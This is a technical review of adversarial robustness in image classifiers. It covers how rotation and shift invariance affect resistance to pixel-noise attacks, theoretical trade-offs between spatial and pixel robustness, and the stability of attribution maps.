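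Training on a wider range of rotations made labels more stable under rotation and less stable under PGD, in both ordinary and equivariant networks. For the ordinary network trained on the full circle, noise of only 2/255 more than halved the share of labels that survived. The network trained on rotations of up to 60 degrees was more resistant, keeping more than 10% of its labels at the same noise level. Both figures are loose bounds read off plotted curves, so they don't give the size of the gap. The same pattern appeared with a second architecture, ResNet18, and on CIFAR-100, MNIST and Tiny ImageNet.

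The loss of accuracy under attack matters only at small budgets. At the usual budget of 8/255, the ordinary VGG16 had only 0.05% accuracy under PGD without rotation training and 0.00% with it. Training on rotations through the full circle raised accuracy on randomly rotated images from 34.0% to 83.8%. Anyone who needs a network to handle rotated images therefore loses little accuracy under attack at the usual budget by training this way.

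Clean accuracy also fell, from 92.9% to 85.0%, which makes the cause of the decline less certain. A network trained on rotations through the full circle has to learn a harder task with the same number of parameters. It is also trained on fewer images like those in the test set, since only one rotation in six falls within 30 degrees of upright. Either effect could leave more upright images close to the point where the predicted label changes, even if insensitivity to rotation did no harm.

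Kamath and colleagues also measured how far the images were from the decision boundary. They used the length of the change found by DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the label. For an ordinary network on MNIST, the *Supplementary Material* reports that the average distance fell from about 5 without rotations to below 4 with rotations through the full circle. Accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.3 fell from about 65% to 20%. Distances also shrank on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and in equivariant networks.

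An accuracy of 65% is high for an MNIST network without adversarial training. Kamath and colleagues normalise the images, so a budget of 0.3 may be a smaller change in their experiments than on the usual scale from 0 to 1. This doesn't affect comparisons among their own networks. The shrinking distance to the boundary mostly remeasures the lost robustness rather than explaining it, because a shorter distance means that less noise is needed. On MNIST, the distance may shrink partly because training on the full circle of rotations gives upright 6s and upside-down 9s different labels, so the boundary has to pass close to both. Rotating a photograph of a deer doesn't make it look like a frog, so the decline on CIFAR-10 needs another cause.

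### Why a linear classifier loses its margin

Singla and colleagues propose a reason why insensitivity to shifts may make pixel attacks easier. Their theorem covers circular shifts, in which pixels that leave the image on one side return on the other, and linear classifiers, which multiply each pixel by a fixed weight, add up the results and choose the class by whether the total exceeds a threshold. The margin of such a classifier is the width of the gap between the two classes, measured at right angles to its flat decision boundary. When the margin is narrow, a little noise is enough to push an image across the boundary.

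Suppose that the classifier must give every shifted copy of an image the same label. An image with d pixels has d circular shifts, and over all of them each pixel value takes each position once. The average score of the shifted copies is therefore

(sum of the weights) × (sum of the pixel values) / d

A linear classifier's average score over all shifted copies of an image depends only on the image's total brightness. If every shifted copy of one image scores higher than every shifted copy of another, the first image's average must also be higher. Two images with the same total brightness have the same average, so no linear classifier that ignores shifts can separate them.

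The same calculation gives the best possible margin. For weights whose squares add up to 1, the sum of the weights is largest when they are all equal to 1/√d. Equal weights also give every shifted copy exactly the same score, so no part of the gap is lost to variation between copies. The score is then

f(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d) / √d

and the margin is the difference in f between the darkest image of the brighter class and the brightest image of the darker class. If the two classes overlap in brightness, there is no margin at all.

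Singla and colleagues illustrate the loss with two images, each in its own class. One has a white dot on a grey background and the other has a black dot in the same place. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, with grey as 0, white as 1 and black as −1. A classifier that may treat positions differently can put all its weight on the pixel with the dot. The images then score 1 and −1, so the margin is 2, and an attacker has to fade the white dot to grey before the label changes.

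A classifier that ignores shifts has to give all 784 pixels the same weight, 1/28. The scores become 1/28 and −1/28, and the margin shrinks to about 0.07. Darkening every pixel by slightly more than 1/784, or 0.0013, now changes the label of the white dot. This is about a sixth of one step on a 256-level brightness scale, and the dot remains plainly white. For a 224 × 224 image, the margin would be 0.009.

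Training can lead neural networks to the same boundary, even though they aren't linear. Singla and colleagues prove this for two-layer networks of infinite width and two training images that are exact negatives of each other, like the dots. A fully connected network, in which every unit has a separate weight for every pixel, ends up with the wide margin, while a convolutional network that averages its features over all positions ends up with the narrow one. Trained networks of ordinary width also showed this difference. Attacks on the dots needed an ℓ2 change of about 1 for the fully connected network and about 1/√d for the convolutional one.

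### Shift invariance on real images

The best-controlled test on real data uses MNIST and a network with a single convolutional layer of 1,000 filters, each as large as the image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. Circular padding extends the image with pixels from the opposite edge, which lets the filters slide further and makes the network less sensitive to shifts. As the padding grew from 0 to 28 pixels, the share of predicted labels that stayed the same after a random shift rose from 18% to 98%. Accuracy under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ PGD attacks fell as the network became more shift-invariant.

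Singla and colleagues also compared fully connected networks with convolutional networks whose output stays the same under any circular shift. The two types had similar clean accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The fully connected networks kept more accuracy under PGD, especially at large budgets, but a random shift left only 16% to 21% of their predicted labels unchanged. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, fully connected networks also withstood attacks better than ResNets, despite having much lower clean accuracy.

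For larger datasets, the comparison uses existing architectures. The percentages below are the shares of images that keep the same predicted label when shifted.

| Dataset | More stable under shifts | Less stable under shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNets, above 75% | AlexNet, 34.8%; a sparse fully connected network, 29.2% |
| ImageNet | Later convolutional networks, above 85% | AlexNet, 78.1% |
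| ImageNet, after pretraining on a larger collection | Two ResNets, 87.2% and 88.3% | Two vision transformers, 83.5% and 78.1% |

In each row, the networks on the right were more robust to PGD. However, these architectures differ in many ways besides their response to shifts, and the less stable CIFAR-10 networks also had lower clean accuracy. Singla and colleagues tested whether the difference could instead be due to batch normalisation, a common technique for rescaling features during training. AlexNet was still more robust than VGG networks without batch normalisation. But one transformer trailed the closer ResNet by less than four points in stability under shifts, a gap that is unlikely to explain a large difference in robustness.

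Experiments on artificial data show that shift invariance can also help. Singla and colleagues trained both kinds of network on signals of 2,000 values and measured the average ℓ2 change an attack needed. One dataset contained random directions at right angles to each other. The second contained sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other.

| Signals | Number per class | Fully connected | Shift-invariant |
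|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 50 | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Random directions | 200 | 0.060 | 0.024 |
| Waves | 50 | 0.129 | 0.272 |
| Waves | 200 | 0.103 | 0.326 |

Shifting a random signal produces many new directions, and a shift-invariant network has to fit them all between the classes. A shifted wave, however, is just another mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so shifts add no new directions to the classes. Every wave also averages to zero, so a linear classifier that ignores shifts could not separate the two classes. The convolutional network nevertheless separated them and was two to three times harder to attack than the fully connected one. The theorem therefore doesn't extend to neural networks in general.

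In a third dataset, Singla and colleagues gave each class a common component that set a minimum margin, and trained only fully connected networks. When the common component was strong, attacks needed almost the same change with 50 signals per class as with 200 (0.181 and 0.170), although the larger set spans many more directions. The researchers tentatively conclude that shift invariance reduces robustness when it brings the classes closer together. Whether it brings them closer depends on the images, so the padding experiment on MNIST cannot establish how much shift invariance reduces robustness on photographs.

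### Equivariant networks without adversarial training

*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (NeurIPS 2025) starts from the opposite expectation. Its main design replaces the first layer of a small convolutional network with parallel branches. One is an ordinary convolution, one is equivariant to quarter turns, and in some versions a third processes the image at several scales. Ordinary layers then process the branches' joined outputs. A cascaded design applies the same operations in sequence, and a fully equivariant design makes every convolutional layer equivariant to quarter turns.

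The table gives accuracy under PGD for networks with ten layers on CIFAR-10. The figures for the ordinary network come from the presentation slides.

| Network | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.0% | not given | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| Fully equivariant | 65.0% | 52.4% | 37.8% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary, adversarially trained | 67.0% | 54.0% | 42.1% | not given |

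The parallel network with rotation and scale branches reached 64.8% accuracy at ε = 0.01, close to the fully equivariant network. The cascaded network's accuracy fell to almost zero under PGD at larger budgets. Under the single-step FGSM attack with ε = 0.05, the fully equivariant network was more accurate than the adversarially trained one (60.2% against 57.3%).

The theoretical argument uses an estimate of robustness called CLEVER, which divides the predicted class's lead by the steepest slope of that lead near the image. If a class leads by 2 and the lead can shrink by at most 40 per unit of noise, then noise below 0.05 cannot change the label. The paper proves that in an equivariant network this slope is the same for an image and its rotated copies. It also argues that the gradient changes little in directions that correspond to the symmetry and much more in others, which should smooth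 the decision boundary.

Neither step shows that an equivariant network is harder to attack. The first result only requires the slope to be the same at all four orientations, so a slope of 400 satisfies it as well as a slope of 4. Kamath and colleagues similarly observe that if a classifier ignores a rotation completely, noise that fools it on the upright image will, once rotated, fool it on the rotated image, so both images are equally easy to attack. The second argument relies on small steps along the symmetry, but there are no small steps between quarter turns of an image. All small pixel noise therefore lies in the directions where the paper expects the gradient to change most.

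The claim depends on the experiments, which used only FGSM and PGD attacks. The paper doesn't give the number of PGD steps or tabulate clean accuracy. It also doesn't test an adaptive attack, which is designed around the particular defence, or AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, some of which don't use the network's gradients. These tests matter because changing the architecture can make gradients less useful to an attacker even when noise that fools the network still exists. PGD clearly worked on the ordinary network, but an attack can be much weaker on one network than on another, as Engstrom and colleagues' gradient search for rotations was. At ε = 0.10, switching from FGSM to PGD cut the fully equivariant network's accuracy from 44.9% to 12.5%, so a longer or better attack might cut it further.

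The paper's own results on CIFAR-10C add to the doubt. This dataset contains CIFAR-10 images with 19 corruptions, such as fog, blur and changes in brightness, and the paper combines each corruption with perturbation levels from 0.01 to 0.04. At 0.01, the network with rotation and scale branches averaged 2.95% accuracy, below the ordinary network's 7.28%. On images with altered brightness it reached only 8.4%, compared with 64.8% under PGD at the same level on unaltered images. The paper doesn't give the depth of the networks in this comparison, and a difference in depth may explain some of the gap, but real robustness should not almost disappear when an image gets brighter. The parallel network without the scale branch averaged 13.6% at 0.01, better than the ordinary network, but it too fell below 1% at 0.03.

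### What could reconcile the results

An earlier test of the same idea found no benefit against pixel attacks. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, compared ordinary networks with three equivariant designs that had equal numbers of parameters. On MNIST, small rotations and shifts fooled a network equivariant to quarter turns 3.4% of the time and an ordinary one 6.2% of the time. But FGSM and DeepFool fooled almost all the networks completely. Dumont and colleagues don't give the FGSM budget, and DeepFool keeps enlarging the noise until the label changes, so its success rate is a poor measure of how much noise it needed. The experiment is evidence against a large benefit, but it could have missed a small one.

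The large disagreement between these studies is unlikely to come from the difference between learning insensitivity from augmented data and building it into the architecture. That difference could explain why Kamath and colleagues' sweeps, which varied the training images, found lower robustness to pixel attacks, while the 2025 results, which came from varying the architecture, showed a benefit. But Singla and colleagues' padding experiment also varied the architecture and found harm. They point out that a shift-invariant design resembles training a fully connected network on every shifted copy of its images. *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels*, by Misof, Kessel and Gerken, also connects data augmentation with equivariant architectures mathematically, for very wide networks.

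The number of transformations matters more. In the example with the dots, a classifier that has to ignore only quarter turns needs equal weights on four pixels, provided the dot is off-centre. Its margin is 1, half the original 2, whereas ignoring all 784 shifts reduced it to 0.07. An equivariant network may lose less, since its final layers don't have to ignore the rotation. This could explain why building in quarter turns does little harm, but it can't explain a rise from 11% to 65%. The 2025 experiments also don't measure how much harm ignoring shifts does, because the ordinary network in the comparison is convolutional too.

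Clean accuracy doesn't explain the pattern either. In Kamath and colleagues' rotation experiment, the less robust network was less accurate, but in Singla and colleagues' tests on SVHN and CIFAR-10, the less robust networks were more accurate.

The disagreement most likely comes from differences in attack strength. Without any adversarial training, the fully equivariant network scored 52.4% at a budget of 0.03, higher than the 44.9% that Kamath and colleagues' adversarially trained VGG16 scored at almost the same budget. Stronger tests have supported a more modest benefit from using equivariance as a constraint when the network makes a prediction. *Robust Perception through Equivariance* (2023) reports that this method raised accuracy under attack by up to 15 points, and that it still improved robustness under two adaptive attacks in which the attacker knew the defence. The code for the 2025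 networks is public, so AutoAttack could be run on them to measure how much of the 52.4% accuracy remains under a stronger attack.

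## Can the conflict between pixel and spatial robustness be proved?

Only a proof can show that the conflict is unavoidable, because a better network or training method might remove a conflict seen in experiments. The existing proofs cover only artificial data and would need further assumptions to apply to real images. Tramèr and Boneh prove a conflict between robustness to pixel noise and robustness to worst-case rotations and shifts, and Kamath and colleagues prove one between pixel noise and random rotations. Both proofs adapt a data model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). Tramèr and Boneh's limit is severe within that model, but Kamath and colleagues' limit is often too loose to matter.

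### One strong feature and many weak ones

The data model has two equally common classes, +1 and −1, and each "image" is a list of d + 1 numbers. One number, the strong feature, equals the true label y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d numbers, the weak features, each follow a normal distribution with mean μy and standard deviation 1, where μ is small.

With d = 10,000 and μ = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. If p = 0.95, the strong feature alone is right 95% of the time, so a classifier trained for the highest clean accuracy will rely on the weak features.

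An attacker with a noise budget of 2μ, here 0.06, moves each weak feature by that amount towards the wrong class. This changes each feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the average of the weak features has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The strong feature can only move from 1 to 0.94, so its sign stays the same.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that for every classifier, at this budget or a larger one,

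adversarial accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × clean error

For p = 0.95, the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% adversarial accuracy. This is because attacked images of one class look like unusual images of the other. When the attack reverses the weak features of a class +1 image whose strong feature is right, the result has the same distribution as an unaltered class −1 image whose strong feature is wrong. The correct label for the attacked image is therefore the wrong label for the unaltered one. Unaltered images with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 1% clean error can misclassify at most a fifth of them. The attack produces images of this kind 95% of the time, and a fifth of 95% is 19%.

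The inequality also caps adversarial accuracy at p. Adversarial accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, since the attacker may leave the image alone. As clean error grows, the inequality's limit rises and clean accuracy falls, and they meet at p. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches this point, with 95% accuracy both with and without noise. More training data would not raise the cap, because it applies even to a classifier designed with full knowledge of the distribution.

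### Hiding the strong feature

Tramèr and Boneh place the features on a two-dimensional grid and represent a rotation or shift as a rearrangement of them. They let the strong feature vary around y instead of being exactly 1 or −1. The weak features all have the same distribution, so rearranging them makes no difference, and a spatial attack only moves the strong feature to one of N positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions.

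Their Theorem 2 states that for every classifier, the average of the error rate under pixel noise and the error rate under the spatial attack is at least

1/2 − O(1/√N)

where O(1/√N) stands for a term that shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √N. A program that always answers +1 has an average error of 1/2, so for large N no classifier does much better than ignoring the image.

The proof starts by swapping the strong feature with the one at a random position among the N. The strong feature differs from the weak ones by about 1, but each weak feature also varies by about 1 at random, so one unusual value among N is hard to detect. The probability of any event differs by O(1/√N) from what it would be if all the features were weak. The same bound holds if the strong feature points to the wrong class.

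The attacker can therefore reverse the second case. Knowing the true label, the attacker picks one of the N values that looks like a strong feature of the wrong class and puts it in the strong feature's place. An image of class +1 then has a strong feature typical of −1 and weak features typical of +1. Pixel noise gives an image of class −1 almost the same distribution, because it leaves the strong feature at about −1 and reverses the weak ones. To classify both correctly, the classifier would have to answer +1 for the first image and −1 for the second, but it can hardly distinguish them. Its accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to at most 1 + O(1/√N).

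Tramèr and Boneh also estimate the limit numerically for N = 49 and at least 200 weak features, when the strong feature has a standard deviation of 1/2. The table lists the errors of three simple classifiers for exactly 200 weak features, where the noise budget is 0.28.

| Classifier | Error under noise | Error under worst-case shifts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the strong feature's position | 8% | almost 100% | 54% |
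| Uses only weak features outside the 49 positions | 96% | 4% | 50% |
| Always answers +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Any classifier (Tramèr and Boneh's estimate) | – | – | at least about 42.5% |

For each attack, there is a classifier with less than 10% error under that attack, so neither kind of robustness is difficult to achieve alone. The two conflict because they require different features.

### Rotating the weak features

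In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, rearranging the weak features doesn't affect accuracy, so spatial accuracy always equals clean accuracy. To model random rotations, Kamath and colleagues therefore gave the weak features a pattern of plus and minus signs. For class +1, weak feature t has a mean of 2cₜ/√d, where cₜ is +1 or −1, and for class −1 the means have the opposite signs. A rotation moves the weak features around in a circle and leaves the strong feature in place, like the central pixel of a picture.

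The pattern comes from a cyclic code, a set of sign patterns that contains every rotated copy of each of its members. For example, a quarter turn changes (+, +, −, −) to (+, −, −, +), which matches the original in two of the four positions. A classifier that adds up the features using the original signs then gets as much evidence against the right class as for it. In the proof's code, any two different patterns disagree in at least three-eighths of their positions.

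Proposition 1 concerns classifiers designed only for accuracy. The best classifier for upright images is at least 97% accurate on them, and the best classifier for any single rotation is at least 97% accurate on images rotated that way. But when a rotation changes an image's pattern, the best upright classifier is at most 85% accurate. The proof in the *Supplementary Material* understates the random variation of the rotated sum. Including the variation of all d features lowers the limit to about 69%. In this model, high accuracy on upright images therefore doesn't imply spatial robustness.

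Theorem 2 then links spatial accuracy, averaged over random rotations, to adversarial accuracy. If adversarial accuracy is at least 1 − η, then

spatial accuracy ≤ ηp/(1 − p)

The converse is that if spatial accuracy is at least 1 − η, then

adversarial accuracy ≤ 1 − (1 − p)(1 − η)/p

Suppose the strong feature is right 60% of the time and the classifier has 55% adversarial accuracy, so p = 0.6 and η = 0.45. Its spatial accuracy is then at most 0.45 × 0.6/0.4 = 67.5%. Conversely, a classifier with 67.5% spatial accuracy has at most 55% adversarial accuracy, since the two bounds are the same inequality solved for different quantities.

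The proof applies the argument of Tsipras and colleagues to each rotation. Noise of up to 4/√d can give an upright image the same distribution as a rotated image whose weak features are reversed. The classifier's adversarial accuracy on upright images therefore can't exceed its accuracy on these rotated images with reversed features. Its accuracy on rotated images without the reversal limits that accuracy. Averaging over the rotations gives the theorem.

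### Where the bound has force

Adversarial accuracy can't exceed p in this model either, so η is at least 1 − p. Putting the smallest possible η into the formula gives a limit of p. For example, if the strong feature is right 90% of the time, the theorem's upper limit on spatial accuracy is never below 90%.

| p | Adversarial accuracy at which the limit falls below 100% | Highest possible adversarial accuracy | Limit on spatial accuracy at that point |
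|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 33.3% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 66.7% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 88.9% | 90% | 90% |

For p = 0.9, the theorem puts no limit on spatial accuracy until adversarial accuracy reaches 88.9%, 1.1 points below its maximum. For p close to 0.5, the theorem can limit spatial accuracy to little better than guessing, but no classifier has good adversarial accuracy in that case. The classifier that uses only the strong feature has accuracy p on both measures. At p = 0.9 it therefore reaches 90% on both, so the conflict does not seem severe.

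A stricter limit follows from applying the original inequality of Tsipras and colleagues to the rotated images:

adversarial accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × (1 − spatial accuracy)

In the example with p = 0.6 and 55% adversarial accuracy, this lowers the limit on spatial accuracy from 67.5% to 63.3%. At p = 0.9, a classifier with 99% spatial accuracy could have no more than 9% adversarial accuracy. The model therefore has a sharp conflict, but only for classifiers whose spatial accuracy exceeds p. The same limit applies to clean accuracy, so the result can't show that the conflict is specific to spatial robustness.

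A modified theorem in the *Supplementary Material* includes a lower limit on spatial accuracy, which counts against a conflict. A rotation changes each weak feature's mean by at most 4/√d, which is within the noise budget. A classifier that withstands the noise must therefore withstand the rotations, so its spatial accuracy is at least as high as its adversarial accuracy. The published formula is slightly weaker because it leaves out one of the rotations. In the example, the classifier's spatial accuracy must be at least 55%.

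This makes the model a poor match for the experiments that motivated it. In Engstrom and colleagues' MNIST experiment, adversarial training nearly eliminated accuracy under worst-case rotations and shifts. A network that withstands pixel noise but fails under rotation can't exist in this model, because the model's rotations amount to small pixel noise. Real rotations usually change some pixels far more than the noise budget allows. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they consider increasing accuracy at a fixed budget rather than training with progressively larger budgets. They also acknowledge a gap between their theorem and the gradual decline in their experiments. The modified theorem was meant to narrow this gap, but in the example its upper limit for quarter turns is 91.9%, looser than the original theorem's 67.5%.

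### From the models to real images

Tramèr and Boneh caution that distributions like theirs are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily imply that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They hypothesize that current networks learn superficial statistics that resemble the features in these distributions. Tsipras and colleagues point out that their model assumes that no classifier is both very accurate and robust, but people may be both when classifying photographs. Even so, a network could get part of its accuracy from fragile features and lose that part in adversarial training.

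Tsipras and colleagues found some support for this on MNIST with linear classifiers. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation was below a certain level. A classifier restricted to the well-correlated pixels was robust without adversarial training. Letting it use more pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, as the model predicts.

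The spatial part of the argument is harder to apply to real images. In Tramèr and Boneh's model, a single pixel carries all the information that noise can't reverse, and the attacker can hide it among random values. A handwritten digit has dozens of bright pixels. A shift moves them all together and preserves their arrangement, so it doesn't hide the information.

For real images, a conflict between the two kinds of robustness is unavoidable if a slightly moved image of one class lies within the noise budget of an image from another, because spatial robustness then requires one label and adversarial robustness the other. Such overlaps seem to be uncommon on MNIST. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) reports a network with 98.7% clean accuracy that kept 92.2% under a strong automated noise attack and 93.6% under a grid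 search of rotations and shifts. Neither attack caused an error on 90.3% of the test images. The average error under the two attacks was 7%, far below the 42.5% in Tramèr and Boneh's example. The paper also proves a harsher limit for artificial data, where no linear classifier beats guessing against noise added to a shifted image, but notes that deeper networks might.

Experiments with a wider set of attacks also found a conflict in only one direction. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) cites Tramèr and Boneh's result as a fundamental limitation, then measures how three epochs of training against one attack change accuracy under the others. Training against pixel noise improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, a group that includes natural corruptions, but training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness to pixel noise. Tramèr and Boneh's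 theorem does not explain this asymmetry, and semantic attacks are too broad a category to test the theorem directly.

### When a classifier is too stable

All these results count a changed label as an error, but noise can also turn a 3 into a 5, and a classifier that still outputs "3" is then wrong because it is too stable. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two errors within a noise budget. In a sensitivity error, the classifier changes its label although people would not. The unchanged "3" is an invariance error, in which the classifier keeps its label although people would change theirs.

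A budget could prevent both errors if images of the same class were always closer to each other than to images of any other class. Pixel distance doesn't have this property. A one-pixel shift can exceed any reasonable budget, while a change of at most 0.4 per pixel can turn one digit into another. A budget small enough to exclude the change of digit doesn't cover the shift, and a larger one requires the classifier to keep a label that has become wrong. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance with the required property is as hard as perfect classification, because the nearest labelled example would then always have the right label.

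To measure invariance errors on MNIST, they took a test digit and searched the training images of other classes for the closest match, allowing for small rotations and shifts. They then moved the digit's pixels towards the match as far as the budget allowed. They also made some examples by hand in an image editor, and asked 40 people to label the results. An example succeeded if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label. At a budget of 0.4, 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded. At the more common budget of 0.3, the rates were 21% and 26%.

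They then tested a network with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set under any noise of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's new answers 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The guarantee is correct, but it is based on the original labels, even when people see a different digit.

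Adversarial training made invariance errors more common. On successful examples with a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network trained on PGD noise of the same size never did, though both had 99% clean accuracy. Only about a fifth of the automated examples succeeded, so this comparison uses few images. Networks trained with budgets from 0 to 0.4 showed the same trend, and even those with budgets below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary network.

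MNIST's test set doesn't reveal this weakness because its digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, so misleading features can still predict the label. For example, an 8 tends to have more bright pixels than other digits, so the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps to identify an 8 in MNIST. This count withstands noise of 0.4 but carries little information about the digit's shape. Tramèr and colleagues call such features overly robust. In their artificial data, noise of just over 0.5 can reverse the feature that defines the true class, while a misleading feature withstands noise of 0.99 and still predicts nearly all the labels.

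Spatial training partly counteracts the problem. Networks trained on digits that were slightly rotated and shifted before the noise was added agreed with people more often than networks trained on noise alone, but less often than an ordinary network. They may still trail the ordinary network because shifting a digit barely changes the number of bright pixels, so this training can't remove every overly robust feature.

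Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks withstood large budgets. For photographs, they cite evidence that noise of 32/255, four times the usual budget of 8/255, can move a CIFAR-10 image from one class towards another. Excessive invariance may also occur at smaller budgets. The 2022 thesis *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* separates images into coarse and fine patterns and finds that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network does not respond at all to some of these patterns. Retraining an ordinary network on 100 slightly altered images was enough to create excessive invariance locally.

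### Theories that narrow the conflict

One response is to change the definition of a robust error. The usual definition requires the output to stay constant for all noise within the budget. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) describe this requirement as an overcorrection towards smoothness. They instead compare the network's output at each noisy image with that image's correct class probabilities. If noise makes a 3 look more like a 5, the output should change accordingly. They call this local equivariance, a different use of the term from the one that involves rotating feature maps. Their networks ranked among the best on RobustBench, a public comparison that uses AutoAttack. However, the correct probabilities for noisy images are unknown in practice, so training can only approximate this goal.

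Robustness to rotations and shifts need not conflict with clean accuracy. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) group images into sets of slightly rotated or shifted versions of the same picture. They assume that each image belongs to exactly one set and that all images in a set have the same label probabilities. Given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss then also has the lowest ordinary loss. If the data also contain every version in each set, the classifier with the lowest ordinary loss must be invariant, meaning that it gives the same output for all images in a set.

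Noise budgets don't divide images into separate sets in this way. Image A may be within the budget of image B, and B within the budget of image C, even though A and C are too far apart. This is why the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved is compatible with Yang and colleagues' result. That result applies to small rotations of digits but not to half turns, which can change the correct label. It compares spatial robustness with clean accuracy and does not cover robustness to pixel noise.

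Chen and Zhu (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks*, address pixel noise more directly by studying the margin between classes. They prove that idealised training of linear networks with built-in symmetries, such as quarter turns, leads to the invariant classifier with the widest margin. This margin is wider than that of a fully connected network trained on the original data, when both are measured on the data together with all their rotated copies. Singla and colleagues found that shift invariance narrows a linear classifier's margin, but they measured it on the original images, so the two results may be compatible.

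The earlier example of a dot on grey shows how both results can be true. A classifier that ignores quarter turns has half the margin on upright images, but the classifier with the wider margin can't separate the images after a quarter turn. Invariance reduces protection against pixel noise if all test images are upright, and provides protection if some are rotated. Kamath and colleagues attacked only upright images in their rotation experiments, and on those images invariance can narrow a linear classifier's best margin but not widen it.

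According to *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026), when the loss is a linear function of the features, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes entirely from the non-robust features and would disappear without them. For other losses, the usefulness of the non-robust features limits how large the trade-off can be. The paper leaves open how to identify features that are both useful and non-robust, and how to replace them without losing accuracy.

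If a classifier must resist two kinds of attack, removing the features that either attack can corrupt may leave too few to classify with. In Tramèr and Boneh's model, noise defeats the weak features and shifts defeat the strong one, so no useful feature withstands both. Whether the same conflict exists in photographs depends on whether enough features, such as an object's overall shape, withstand both attacks.

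## How are stable predictions and stable explanations connected mathematically?

For integrated gradients (IG) and other methods whose pixel scores add up to the output, an attribution map that barely changes under noise guarantees that the output barely changes. A stable output doesn't guarantee a stable map, because noise can rearrange the scores without changing their total. With plain gradient maps, a stable map doesn't guarantee a stable output either, since the map can stay identical while the label changes.

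Stability is also different from sparsity and object alignment, two other properties that researchers report for the maps of robust classifiers. A map is sparse if most of its scores are close to zero, and object-aligned if its high scores fall on the object in the picture. Maps that are blank for every image are perfectly stable but explain nothing.

### The completeness bound

Suppose that a map A satisfies completeness, so its scores add up to the class score F(x) minus the score of the baseline. Noise δ changes the image but not the baseline, which therefore cancels out. The change in the class score equals the sum of the changes in the pixel scores, and a sum can't exceed the total of its absolute values:

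|F(x + δ) − F(x)| = |Σᵢ (Aᵢ(x + δ) − Aᵢ(x))| ≤ Σᵢ |Aᵢ(x + δ) − Aᵢ(x)|

The right-hand side is the ℓ1 distance between the two maps. Singh and colleagues use this inequality to connect attributional and adversarial robustness. If a two-pixel map goes from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.1), the ℓ1 distance is 0.2 and the class score also changes by 0.2. If it goes to (0.1, 0.7) instead, the ℓ1 distance is 1.0 but the class score doesn't change.

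In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) deliberately changed a network's explanations while keeping its predictions stable. They altered ImageNet photographs almost invisibly until the explanation map of one photograph resembled that of another, so that a picture of a dog, for example, received the map for a picture of a cat. They did this for six attribution methods, including integrated gradients, with 100 images each. Every predicted class stayed the same and the network's outputs typically changed by about 0.001, so a stable score is not evidence of a stable map.

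The bound holds for all noise, but attribution attacks use only noise that leaves the label unchanged. Robustness figures from these attacks therefore give no upper limit on how much label-changing noise within the same budget can alter the attribution.

A strong enough result in ℓ1 distance would close this gap. Suppose a network assigns "horse" a probability of 0.9, and no label-preserving noise within the budget changes the IG map of that probability by more than 0.3. The label can change only once the probability has fallen to 0.5 or less. If an attacker increases the noise gradually, the map must have changed by almost 0.4 just before the label does. This contradicts the assumption, so no noise within the budget can change the label.

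This argument can rarely be applied to published results, because most of them are top-k intersections and rank correlations. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) note in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that these measures use only the order of the attribution scores, not their values. If noise halves every score in a map, the order stays the same, but the difference between the class score and the baseline score also halves.

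### A linear classifier with 10,000 pixels

A linear classifier shows how much the choice of attribution map matters. Take an image of 10,000 pixels with brightness values close to 0.5, and give half the pixels a weight of 0.01 and the other half a weight of −0.01. The class score is the weighted sum of the brightness values, and the classifier answers "yes" if it is above zero. Suppose the image scores 2.

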